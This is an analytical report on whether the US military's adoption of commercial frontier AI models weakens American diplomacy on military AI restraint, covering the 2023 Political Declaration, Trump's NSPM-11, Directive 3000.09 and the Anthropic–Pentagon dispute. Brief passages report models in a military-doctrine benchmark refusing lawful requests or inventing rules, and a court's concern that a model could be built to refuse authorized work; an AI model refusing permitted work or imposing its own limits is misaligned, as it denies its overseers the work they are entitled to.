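# Whether commercial frontier AI in the US military weakens American diplomacy on military restraint

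## What American restraint diplomacy is and how military use of commercial models could affect it

Since 2023 the United States has asked other governments to limit how their armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI), while bringing commercial AI systems into its own forces. Critics argue that these purchases have made its diplomacy less believable. Some American officials argue instead that the country's main rival is willing to discuss the subject only because the United States leads in AI.

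Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build them mainly for civilian customers. A single model can summarize intelligence reports, write software and draft a plan of operations. Integration means that US forces buy these models, deploy them and use them in operations. Much of it is decision support, in which AI informs or recommends a military decision without carrying it out. *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's model Claude as deeply embedded in classified American systems for analysis, operational planning and intelligence work.

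Restraint diplomacy means trying to get states to accept limits or safeguards on their own military use of AI, whether by treaty, pledge or joint statement. The United States has taken part in three main efforts. The Political Declaration of 2023 is a list of responsible practices that American officials drew up and invited other states to endorse; 47 states had done so by late November of that year (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*). States met at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, each time to agree on a common text. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

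Donald Trump and Xi reached a further understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as an agreement that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A commitment about military AI in general would cover far more decisions than one about nuclear launch, but "involving" a human may require less than leaving that human in control.

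### Treaties, pledges and confidence-building measures

A treaty creates legal duties for the states that join it. If one of them breaks it, the others can call the breach unlawful and, depending on the treaty, turn to inspectors or a court. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 they still disagreed about whether new rules were necessary, let alone legally binding ones.

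A political pledge is a government's public promise to behave in a certain way. It creates no legal duty, but a government that breaks it faces embarrassment and loses trust. Lawyers call such texts soft law, and the Political Declaration is an example. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, stress that it neither changes the endorsing states' existing obligations nor adds new ones. Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, had helped develop the declaration.

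Confidence-building measures have a more modest purpose. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) defines them as voluntary, non-binding steps that reduce opacity and help rivals communicate, so that an accident is less likely to escalate. One example is a channel for reporting AI incidents, which leaves both sides free to build and deploy what they like.

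All of the American efforts above rest on soft law, so they are sensitive to American conduct. Little supports a pledge except the behavior of the states that promote it, whereas a treaty obligation survives one member's bad example, at least for a time, because the other members remain legally bound.

### Four ways integration could weaken the diplomacy

Suppose a coastal state pledges that every military AI system will have a defined use and pass tests for that use. The officials who sign the pledge are thinking of a program that finds mines in sonar images. Two years later, the navy buys a general-purpose language model for all its offices. Staff use it to summarize reports and write letters. Then one headquarters starts asking it which foreign ships a patrol should stop, though nobody has tested it for that use.

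The pledge now faces four problems. Other signatories can accuse the navy of breaking it. The navy's lawyers can answer that the drafters had mine-finding programs in mind and that the words have no clear meaning for a model with hundreds of uses. The headquarters has come to like the tool and may resist any tighter rule, with help from the company that sells it. A neighboring state may decide that the pledge was only meant to look responsible during a naval build-up. Critics of American policy make all four complaints about the United States, and each complaint needs its own evidence.

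Fast adoption alone does not show that American practice contradicts American promises. The Political Declaration allows for military AI, and its stated goals include preserving states' ability to develop and use the technology responsibly. A critic has to name a measure in the text, such as rigorous testing, document an American practice that departs from it, and show that other governments noticed. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told agencies to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay" and to ensure that no company could prevent their use, but he also required testing, evaluation, validation and verification. BISI's *Pentagon AI Integration and Anthropic*, a think-tank commentary, argues that the Pentagon's push for fewer restrictions widens the gap between diplomatic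 ambition and operational reality. It may well be right about the trend, but it does not identify a breach. Records of skipped tests, or of a model that shaped a strike without proper oversight, would be much stronger evidence, while records of careful testing before each new use would count against the charge.

A pledge can also become less effective without anyone breaking it. States that endorse the Declaration agree that military AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and undergo testing within them. Steene and Jenks explain that this matters because a system is more likely to produce unintended results when its use is less well defined. A frontier model has no single use. Boulanin (2025) points out in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* that formal methods for evaluating the reliability of generative AI do not yet exist, and that trials cannot reproduce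 every situation a system might meet.

The wording may still cover more than this suggests. Steene and Jenks make clear that it applies to decision support as well as weapons, so it includes a chatbot in a planning cell. A military could also define and test each use separately, even where one model serves them all. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark that measures language models against military doctrine, gives some idea of how. The models were better at picking out facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at applying proportionality (the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage) under uncertainty. Some invented rules, and others refused lawful requests. Participants in the workshop recorded in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) thought that governments could add measures for such models to the Declaration, and Boulanin likewise considers most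 of the safeguards already under discussion still relevant. How well the Declaration fits these models therefore depends largely on how forces deploy them. The problem would be serious if all staff had a license with no list of approved uses, but approving and testing each use separately would do much to solve it.

Limits on military AI need support at home as well as abroad. A command that has built its planning around a model has something to lose if diplomats agree to restrict it, and a company that earns money from the work has reason to side with the command. Boulanin does not rule out that companies will lobby procurement agencies to relax their safety and certification requirements. In early 2026 the Pentagon did resist limits, but it was resisting a supplier that wanted them. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while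 the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use." Duffy's *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk on February 27. Dorsey and colleagues feared that other suppliers would conclude from the dispute that responsible design is bad business. If they did, industry could still side with the Pentagon.

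It is harder to show that such quarrels affect diplomacy. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) observes that the most consequential decisions about military AI now come out of contract negotiations, not legislatures or international forums. This is a reason to watch the contracts, but it does not establish that anyone blocked an international text. Evidence of that would be testimony, lobbying records or negotiators' accounts showing that a military command or a company opposed particular wording because of a model it was using or selling. If the same offices had objected to similar wording before they had the models, something other than the models explains their opposition.

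Foreign governments draw their own conclusions about American motives. In March 2026, a reporter asked Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defense ministry, about the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies and the reported use of their tools in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang condemned "the unrestricted application of AI by the military", according to Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world*. He also opposed using an advantage in AI to seek absolute military hegemony, according to the transcript in Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*. General-purpose models could add to such suspicion because, as *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) suggests, they make it harder to tell civilian from military intentions.

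Chinese official statements are still weak evidence. Beijing benefits when Washington looks reckless, and Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, call the criticism hypocritical because the Chinese military is itself pursuing AI-enabled warfare. The evidence would be much stronger if a government that had endorsed the Declaration stopped cooperating and cited American practice as its reason. Some governments might instead respond to American conduct by wanting more rules. Experts quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic Pentagon dispute reverberates in European capitals* thought that the Anthropic dispute and the strikes on Iran had made a theoretical debate urgent. Distrust of Washington could therefore damage American diplomacy while helping the wider cause of restraint.

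### Three arguments that integration helps

During the Beijing summit of May 2026, Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead in AI, and said this lead was why Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). But Bessent was talking about American AI as a whole, and a country can have the best models without giving them to its armed forces. His argument supports military integration only if military use itself adds to China's interest in talking. It would be good evidence of this if Chinese negotiators cited American deployments as a reason to talk. On the other side, Lonergan cites a 2021 Chinese position paper on regulating military AI that already contained warnings about strategic miscalculation and escalation. Beijing's concern with the subject therefore predates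 the arrival of frontier models in US forces.

A state might also use a capability already in service as a bargaining chip, offering to limit it or give it up in return for a concession. The clearest proof would be an agreement in which Washington promised not to use models for a named purpose and Beijing gave up something in return. Trump and Xi made no such exchange in September 2026. They agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan notes that these would not restrain AI innovation on either side and include no means of verification or enforcement. Such talks can come before a trade, but commanders may grow less willing to give up a model the longer they depend on it. Integration could therefore give the United States something to trade while making a trade harder to approve at home.

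The remaining argument is that a state with experience of a technology writes better rules for it. The Declaration offers some support. Its drafters took the paragraph on unintended bias from the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and Steene and Jenks illustrate senior oversight with the reviews that the Pentagon requires under Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, warn of the opposite case, in which negotiators write rules that no longer match the systems they are meant to govern. If using a technology does improve the rules for it, the spread of frontier models should lead to more precise rules that other states can read and copy. In NSPM-11 Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that, but he also ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues.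 Foreign governments cannot adopt lessons that stay in classified documents, even though those lessons may improve American practice.

### What to compare the results with

Weakening can mean that fewer states sign agreements, that the texts contain less, that signatories do less to carry them out, or that the United States itself stays away. Some of this has happened. The United States voted for a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against its successor in 2025, and it did not endorse the REAIM text of 2026. But comparing 2024 with 2026 cannot establish that commercial models were responsible, because much else changed in between. Bruun and colleagues attribute the changed vote in part to the new administration and to greater geopolitical tension. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that delegates at A Coruña said strained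 relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign. A government that dislikes international commitments and wants AI in its forces quickly will pull back from these agreements and adopt commercial models at the same time, even if neither causes the other.

Isolating the effect of commercial models would require comparing the United States with a version of itself that had the same presidents, rivals and wars but no commercial models in its forces. Nobody can observe that version, but some evidence can partly substitute for it. If Washington withdrew just as fast from agreements unrelated to AI, the models probably explain little. They would explain more if the American position hardened only where the uses of these models were at stake, or if it hardened soon after a deployment and before the change of government. The early timing does not suggest that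 the models simply damaged diplomacy. Anthropic's partnership with the software company Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which gave US defense and intelligence agencies access to Claude, dates from November 2024, the same month as the statement by Biden and Xi. Integration at that stage did not prevent an agreement, at least on a subject as narrow as nuclear launch.

Apparent successes also need to be compared with what might have happened without military use of commercial models. Trump and Xi reached their understanding in Shenzhen five months after Trump had ordered faster adoption of frontier models, but this does not show that the adoption was harmless or helpful. Without it, Xi might have agreed to something more specific, or might have seen no reason to discuss the matter.

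## How commercial frontier models entered US forces, 2024 to 2026

### Contracts and access

Frontier models first reached American forces through companies that already did defense work. In a November 2024 partnership, Anthropic supplied Claude, while Palantir and Amazon Web Services supplied the software and secure cloud that agencies used to run it. A month later, OpenAI and Anduril, a weapons maker, announced they would work together on defenses against drones, which brought a frontier developer closer to the firing of weapons.

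Anthropic sued the government in 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in that case, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won agreements with the same ceiling that summer. The Pentagon could spend at most $800 million under the four agreements, and the companies may have earned much less.

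Access then widened from specialists to ordinary staff. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini, to its roughly three million military, civilian and contractor personnel. Talks about adding Claude to the platform had begun that fall and led to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In a section titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism," he ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every department contract for AI services. A supplier that signs such a clause cannot forbid a lawful use, even one that departs from the Political Declaration.

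In May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. Hegseth's January order applied to AI contracts generally, so these companies probably also accepted "any lawful use" terms, though some may have negotiated safeguards alongside them.

### What forces do with the models

A contract shows that the military may use a model, but little about what it uses the model for. Office work is the easiest use to document. Rules for writing military software with AI took effect on September 8, 2026, as Harper reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026). A month later the Pentagon announced a trial of AI to help manage the classification and handling of sensitive information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). Neither the rules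 nor the trial involves a decision to use force, and neither conflicts with anything the United States has asked of other governments.

Most of the evidence on intelligence analysis concerns what the military was permitted to do with the models rather than what it did. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted press reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer model Mythos around April 2026, weeks after Hegseth declared the company a security risk.

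Targeting support is more contentious. The Maven Smart System is Palantir software that combines sensor data and intelligence to help staff find and track possible targets. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Western coverage, relays reports that US forces planning operations against Iran used a version of Maven built on Claude to select targets. The US military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. These reports are consistent with a memorandum of March 2, 2026, in which Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology in "warfighting systems" during active operations.

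These sources make it likely that Claude supported targeting in some way, but they do not show whether it summarized reports about places that officers had already chosen or proposed and ranked new targets. An officer who works through a ranked list of several hundred targets, with a minute for each, makes the final call on every strike but exercises much less judgment than one who built the list. Without records of how staff used the system, nobody outside the government can tell which of these Claude did.

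According to Anthropic's account in the court record, which the government did not rebut, cloud providers and the Pentagon evaluate each new Claude model before officials approve it for operations. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. This account is evidence against any claim that the Pentagon skips testing altogether, but it does not establish that anyone tested targeting as a separate use, which the Declaration's wording seems to call for.

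Of the military uses of these models, weapons autonomy, in which a system selects and attacks targets on its own, has the least evidence. Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over whether to permit this use in the future, and the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for it, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The argument that integration contradicts American diplomacy therefore rests mainly on decision support.

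### Trump's June 2026 memorandum

Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026. It replaced NSM-25, Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, and associated guidance whose subjects included nuclear launch decisions. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

Trump organized the policy around four pillars. Under "adoption", agencies must remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Under "adaptation", they should use commercial and open-source technology from a range of suppliers, and build their own where security or the mission requires it. "Assurance" covers reliability and control. "Accountability" forbids censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and keeps commanders answerable for how their people use AI.

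None of the four pillars requires a person to approve a use of force. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. A commander could meet that standard by reviewing strikes afterward and adjusting the system. In the text the White House published, the phrase "human oversight" appears only where Trump accuses competitors of neglecting it. For limits on autonomous weapons, the memorandum relies on Directive 3000.09.

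The assurance pillar also contains the strictest rule for suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company has the capability to prevent the use of an AI system on which US personnel depend, to disable or degrade it, or to modify it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Any armed force would want to know that a vendor cannot switch off its software during a battle. But "prevent use" could also cover a contract term that forbids certain missions, and on that reading the rule also stops suppliers from restricting how the military uses their systems.

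Trump backed the rule with a penalty. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, including contracts on which they are subcontractors. A company that objects to one use could now lose its other government work too. An agency can grant exceptions of up to a year, which it must report to the White House within 30 days. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists this provision among the main points for contractors.

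The memorandum also includes precautions. Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. He also ordered a course to train personnel in using AI and called for a test range. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's commitments on rights as lip service. The testing methods would be better evidence than either side's description because foreign officials could compare them with what the Declaration promises, but Trump required publication only "where appropriate."

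### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the current public version of Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, although it may find, track and prioritize them itself. A specific group can be a particular flotilla but not a type of ship.

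The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to approve most of them twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development begins. For the second approval, before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, the reviewers check that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will break off the attack or consult the operator if it cannot. They also look for realistic testing and a legal review.

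Several kinds of weapon need no such review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks by hitting objects rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons when the military need is urgent.

All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive's glossary does not define this phrase. A commander might, for example, send an armed drone to search a stretch of sea for six hours and attack any missile boat of a certain type. The commander has judged the area, the time and the kind of target, but nobody looks at a particular boat before the drone fires. Reviewers could reasonably find this enough judgment in open water during a war and too little in a busy strait. The phrase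 lets them adapt to circumstances, but a foreign government cannot learn from the text whether the United States would approve that drone.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, a limit that matters more for frontier models. A language model that recommends targets to a planning staff would normally fall outside it, even if the staff then launches a missile that the directive covers. The best-known American rule on military autonomy therefore barely applies to the use for which the evidence on Claude is strongest.

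Fast adoption could also strain the weapons review process. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms change enough to take it outside the earlier approval. Anthropic has to train a complete replacement for a Claude model rather than patch it like ordinary software. If a frontier model ever controlled target selection, each new version could trigger another review. Trump has told agencies to adopt the newest models quickly, so officials would then have to either slow down the updates or loosen the test for what counts as a substantial change.

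Trump's deadline for a revised directive fell on September 3, 2026. It is unclear whether Hegseth met it, and no revised text is known to be public. Lawyers disagreed beforehand about how much should change. Crowell & Moring thought the update could radically alter the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued that the definitions should be updated, not replaced, though he also saw no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Until Hegseth publishes a new version, American diplomats can show other governments only the 2023 text, which those governments know the president has ordered changed.

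### Targeting doctrine and a command for drones

In late June 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing internal documents, that the Pentagon had revised its doctrine for choosing targets. According to Sputnik, the new text stresses that humans initiate actions under current rules, but says the military may move to systems in which AI initiates an action under human control. It also warns that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress may require fully autonomous systems. A spokesman for the Joint Chiefs of Staff attributed the revision to several years of study.

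This account has passed through two languages and a Russian state outlet, so its wording may differ from the original. If it is broadly right, the doctrine keeps the present rule but prepares officers for a looser one. The change would be large, because an attack that AI initiates under human control may go ahead unless someone steps in, whereas an attack that a human must initiate doesn't happen until someone decides that it should.

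The organization of the forces is moving in the same direction. On September 30, Hegseth announced a planned Autonomous Warfare Command at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026), and each service would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

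Officials plan to send Trump their choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by January 7 and to reach a first level of readiness by October 1, 2027, according to a November 30 memorandum described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, but the memorandum states that the defense secretary could delegate authority he already has if Congress does not pass legislation.

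Despite its name, the command exists mainly to buy and use large numbers of cheap drones. A pilot can fly a drone by remote control, and a drone that navigates by itself does not need a language model. The command's creation is therefore weak evidence about commercial frontier models. It better supports a rival explanation of the American retreat from diplomacy, that the Pentagon wanted more autonomy in its forces regardless of what frontier developers were selling.

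### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon initially accepted these bans, and gave the company its clearance and its $200 million agreement while both were in force. In the fall of 2025, during the talks about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two bans.

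Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, explained the refusal in emails to Michael over the following months. Anthropic believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also held that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. This second position was stricter than American policy, since Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass review.

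Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which the government can use to compel companies to supply what national security requires.

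At 3:47 p.m. that day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from all commercial activity with the company. Formal papers followed in early March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Negotiations continued, and on March 4 Michael wrote to Amodei about a new draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

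OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Both said the agreement included a "safety layer," which Amodei dismissed in a message to his staff as "safety theater." Whether he was right depends on who can change the safeguards. A clause that repeats current law or Pentagon policy restrains the Pentagon only as long as that law or policy stays the same, and Hegseth can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without asking a supplier. Anthropic wanted limits that would have stayed in force after such a change.

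### The court rulings

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that one designation rested on a statute about the Pentagon's own national security systems, and the other on a separate procurement law. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked the first designation on March 26. The D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington refused on April 8 to suspend the second. The court weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

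On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had also denied it a fair process. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a danger, and that officials later discussed working with the company on Mythos.

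The D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform authorized work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The ruling allows the Pentagon to continue removing Claude and excluding it from defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the court to agree. The case was still open in mid-November.

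The rulings conflict partly because the statutes differ, but the judges also focused on different stages of supplying a model. Lin relied on evidence that Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivery, shut it down or see what the Pentagon types into it. Katsas was concerned about what the company might build into a model before delivery. Lin's evidence does not fully resolve that concern, though the Pentagon might catch an unwanted refusal in its own tests. The concern would also apply to every other developer, since all of them decide during training what their models will and will not do.

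### Who should set the limits

The government's first argument is about democratic control. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws, and officers answer to both, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Fox News quoted Todd Blanche as saying that operational control belongs to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company." The government also raised a practical concern. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to seek an exception to a red line. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty caused when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses.

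Critics accept that the Pentagon can choose its suppliers, but they object to the punishment. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin agreed that it could choose any vendor. The trade group CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that the appeals ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that American companies could now face penalties for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Developers are often the first to learn where their models fail, and they may keep quiet if a warning could lose them federal business.

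The government has the better argument on who should decide how the military uses a model, because an armed force could not plan around a supplier that grants permission mission by mission. But its critics have the better argument on how it treated Anthropic for disagreeing. The disagreement was a reason to end a contract, but it did not require banning military contractors from doing non-defense business with the company.

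A state that will not let a supplier restrict its forces may still accept restrictions from other states in return for something it wants, so a foreign government could easily read too much into the episode. Hegseth objected to a company holding a veto, and a treaty would raise a different question because elected officials would have agreed to it. Michael's March 4 email even suggests that the Pentagon was willing to sign some agreed wording.

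The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, but it would not accept a contract that ruled them out. A diplomat who hears that the United States has no plans for a certain weapon should therefore ask whether it would put that in writing. The existing written limits on autonomous weapons are mostly executive policy, which a president or defense secretary can revise alone and partly in secret. A foreign government that wants American restraint to last beyond one administration has reason to prefer a commitment in law.

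A foreign government could not rely on the companies to tell it whether the United States was keeping its word. Anthropic's two prohibitions were contract terms with no technical means of enforcement, and the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model. Even if every supplier had insisted on the same terms, checking compliance would still have depended on what the Pentagon chose to report.

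## The 2023 Political Declaration

### From an American draft to a shared text

The State Department published the Political Declaration on February 16, 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague. It listed twelve practices for militaries that use AI, most of which were already American policy. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in a journal of international law, the State Department was offering everyone else principles that the Pentagon and NATO had written for themselves. At the summit Bonnie Jenkins, then the under secretary of state for arms control, called the American approach "responsible speed", meaning that a military should pursue the benefits of AI while taking care to use it safely and lawfully. By late October the State Department had not announced endorsements from any other governments.

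In November 2023 the United States released a new version, whose wording it had negotiated with other governments. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* now has ten measures. Under these, a state should adopt principles for its forces, take steps such as legal reviews to keep its use of AI lawful, reduce unintended bias, and train the people who use AI or approve its use. It should give military AI explicit, well-defined uses and test it rigorously within them. Senior officials should oversee applications with serious consequences, and systems should have safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch them off. Endorsing states also promise to publish appropriate information about how they carry out the measures, keep discussing military AI with one another, and promote the measures elsewhere.

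The February text, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces, was stricter in several places.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans keep control of all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | No mention |
| Human judgment | Personnel exercise appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Personnel exercise "appropriate care" |
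| Switching systems off | States build systems so that they can be disengaged or deactivated | Deactivation is one example of an appropriate safeguard |
| Senior oversight | Covers "all" high-consequence capabilities | Drops "all", but oversight must be effective and appropriate |
| Records | Auditable | Auditable by, and transparent to, the state's own defense personnel |
| Over-trust in machines | No mention | Training should reduce it |
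| Exports | States discuss how to apply the practices to AI they export | No mention |

The declaration did drop its measure on nuclear weapons. According to Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, many signatories were reluctant to agree to limits on nuclear weapons because they thought doing so would make the weapons seem legitimate. The United States kept the policy as its own. It had made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022, and in May 2026 the Trump administration repeated that a human would stay "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The deletion is therefore weak evidence about American intentions. It also happened a year before Anthropic's partnership brought Claude to defense agencies, so commercial models cannot have caused it.

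Depp called the remaining changes either improvements or very minor. Most seem to be, but the deletion of "appropriate levels of human judgment" matters more than he allowed. The phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, and American negotiators still use it in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* notes. The Declaration's endorsers never agreed to the phrase. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy apparently removed this requirement for operators of autonomous weapons. Trump's order in June to update the directive suggests that the directive was still in force. Even if Human Rights Watch is right, dropping the requirement would not in itself violate any of the Declaration's ten measures.

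### Who endorsed it and who stayed out

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsers on November 1, 2023. There were 31 besides the United States, and the number had grown to 45 when the State Department formally launched the Declaration on November 13 (Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support*). By March 2024 the total, including the United States, was 54 (Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024)). More than half were European, but the list also included Japan, Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic.

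China was the most conspicuous absentee (Wang, in *US-led AI declaration*). Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel also stayed out, and only three of the nine states with nuclear weapons, the United States, Britain and France, endorsed the text. Depp was also concerned that two friendly countries, Norway and the Philippines, had not signed by March 2024. Norway is a NATO member. The United States might want to base autonomous systems in the Philippines, and a disagreement about the systems' safety could make it harder for the two militaries to work together.

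These absences limit what the Declaration could have achieved even with full American support. Depp pointed out that talking only to states that already agree "does little to change behavior", because it only writes down an existing norm. Opponents of integration also cannot count China's refusal as damage from the use of commercial frontier models, because China declined to join in 2023, before those models had any documented place in US forces.

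### The plenary, the working groups and the halt

The endorsing states held their first plenary near Washington on March 19 and 20, 2024. Forty-six of them attended, and 14 countries that had not endorsed the declaration came as observers. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) describes the three working groups the endorsing states set up to put the measures into practice.

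The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which covered defined uses, testing and safeguards. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, said these were the technical areas where the United States thought it had the most to offer. Canada and Portugal led work on accountability, including training and documentation, and Austria led work on oversight, including legal reviews and the role of senior officials. The groups had about a year before the next plenary, planned for 2025.

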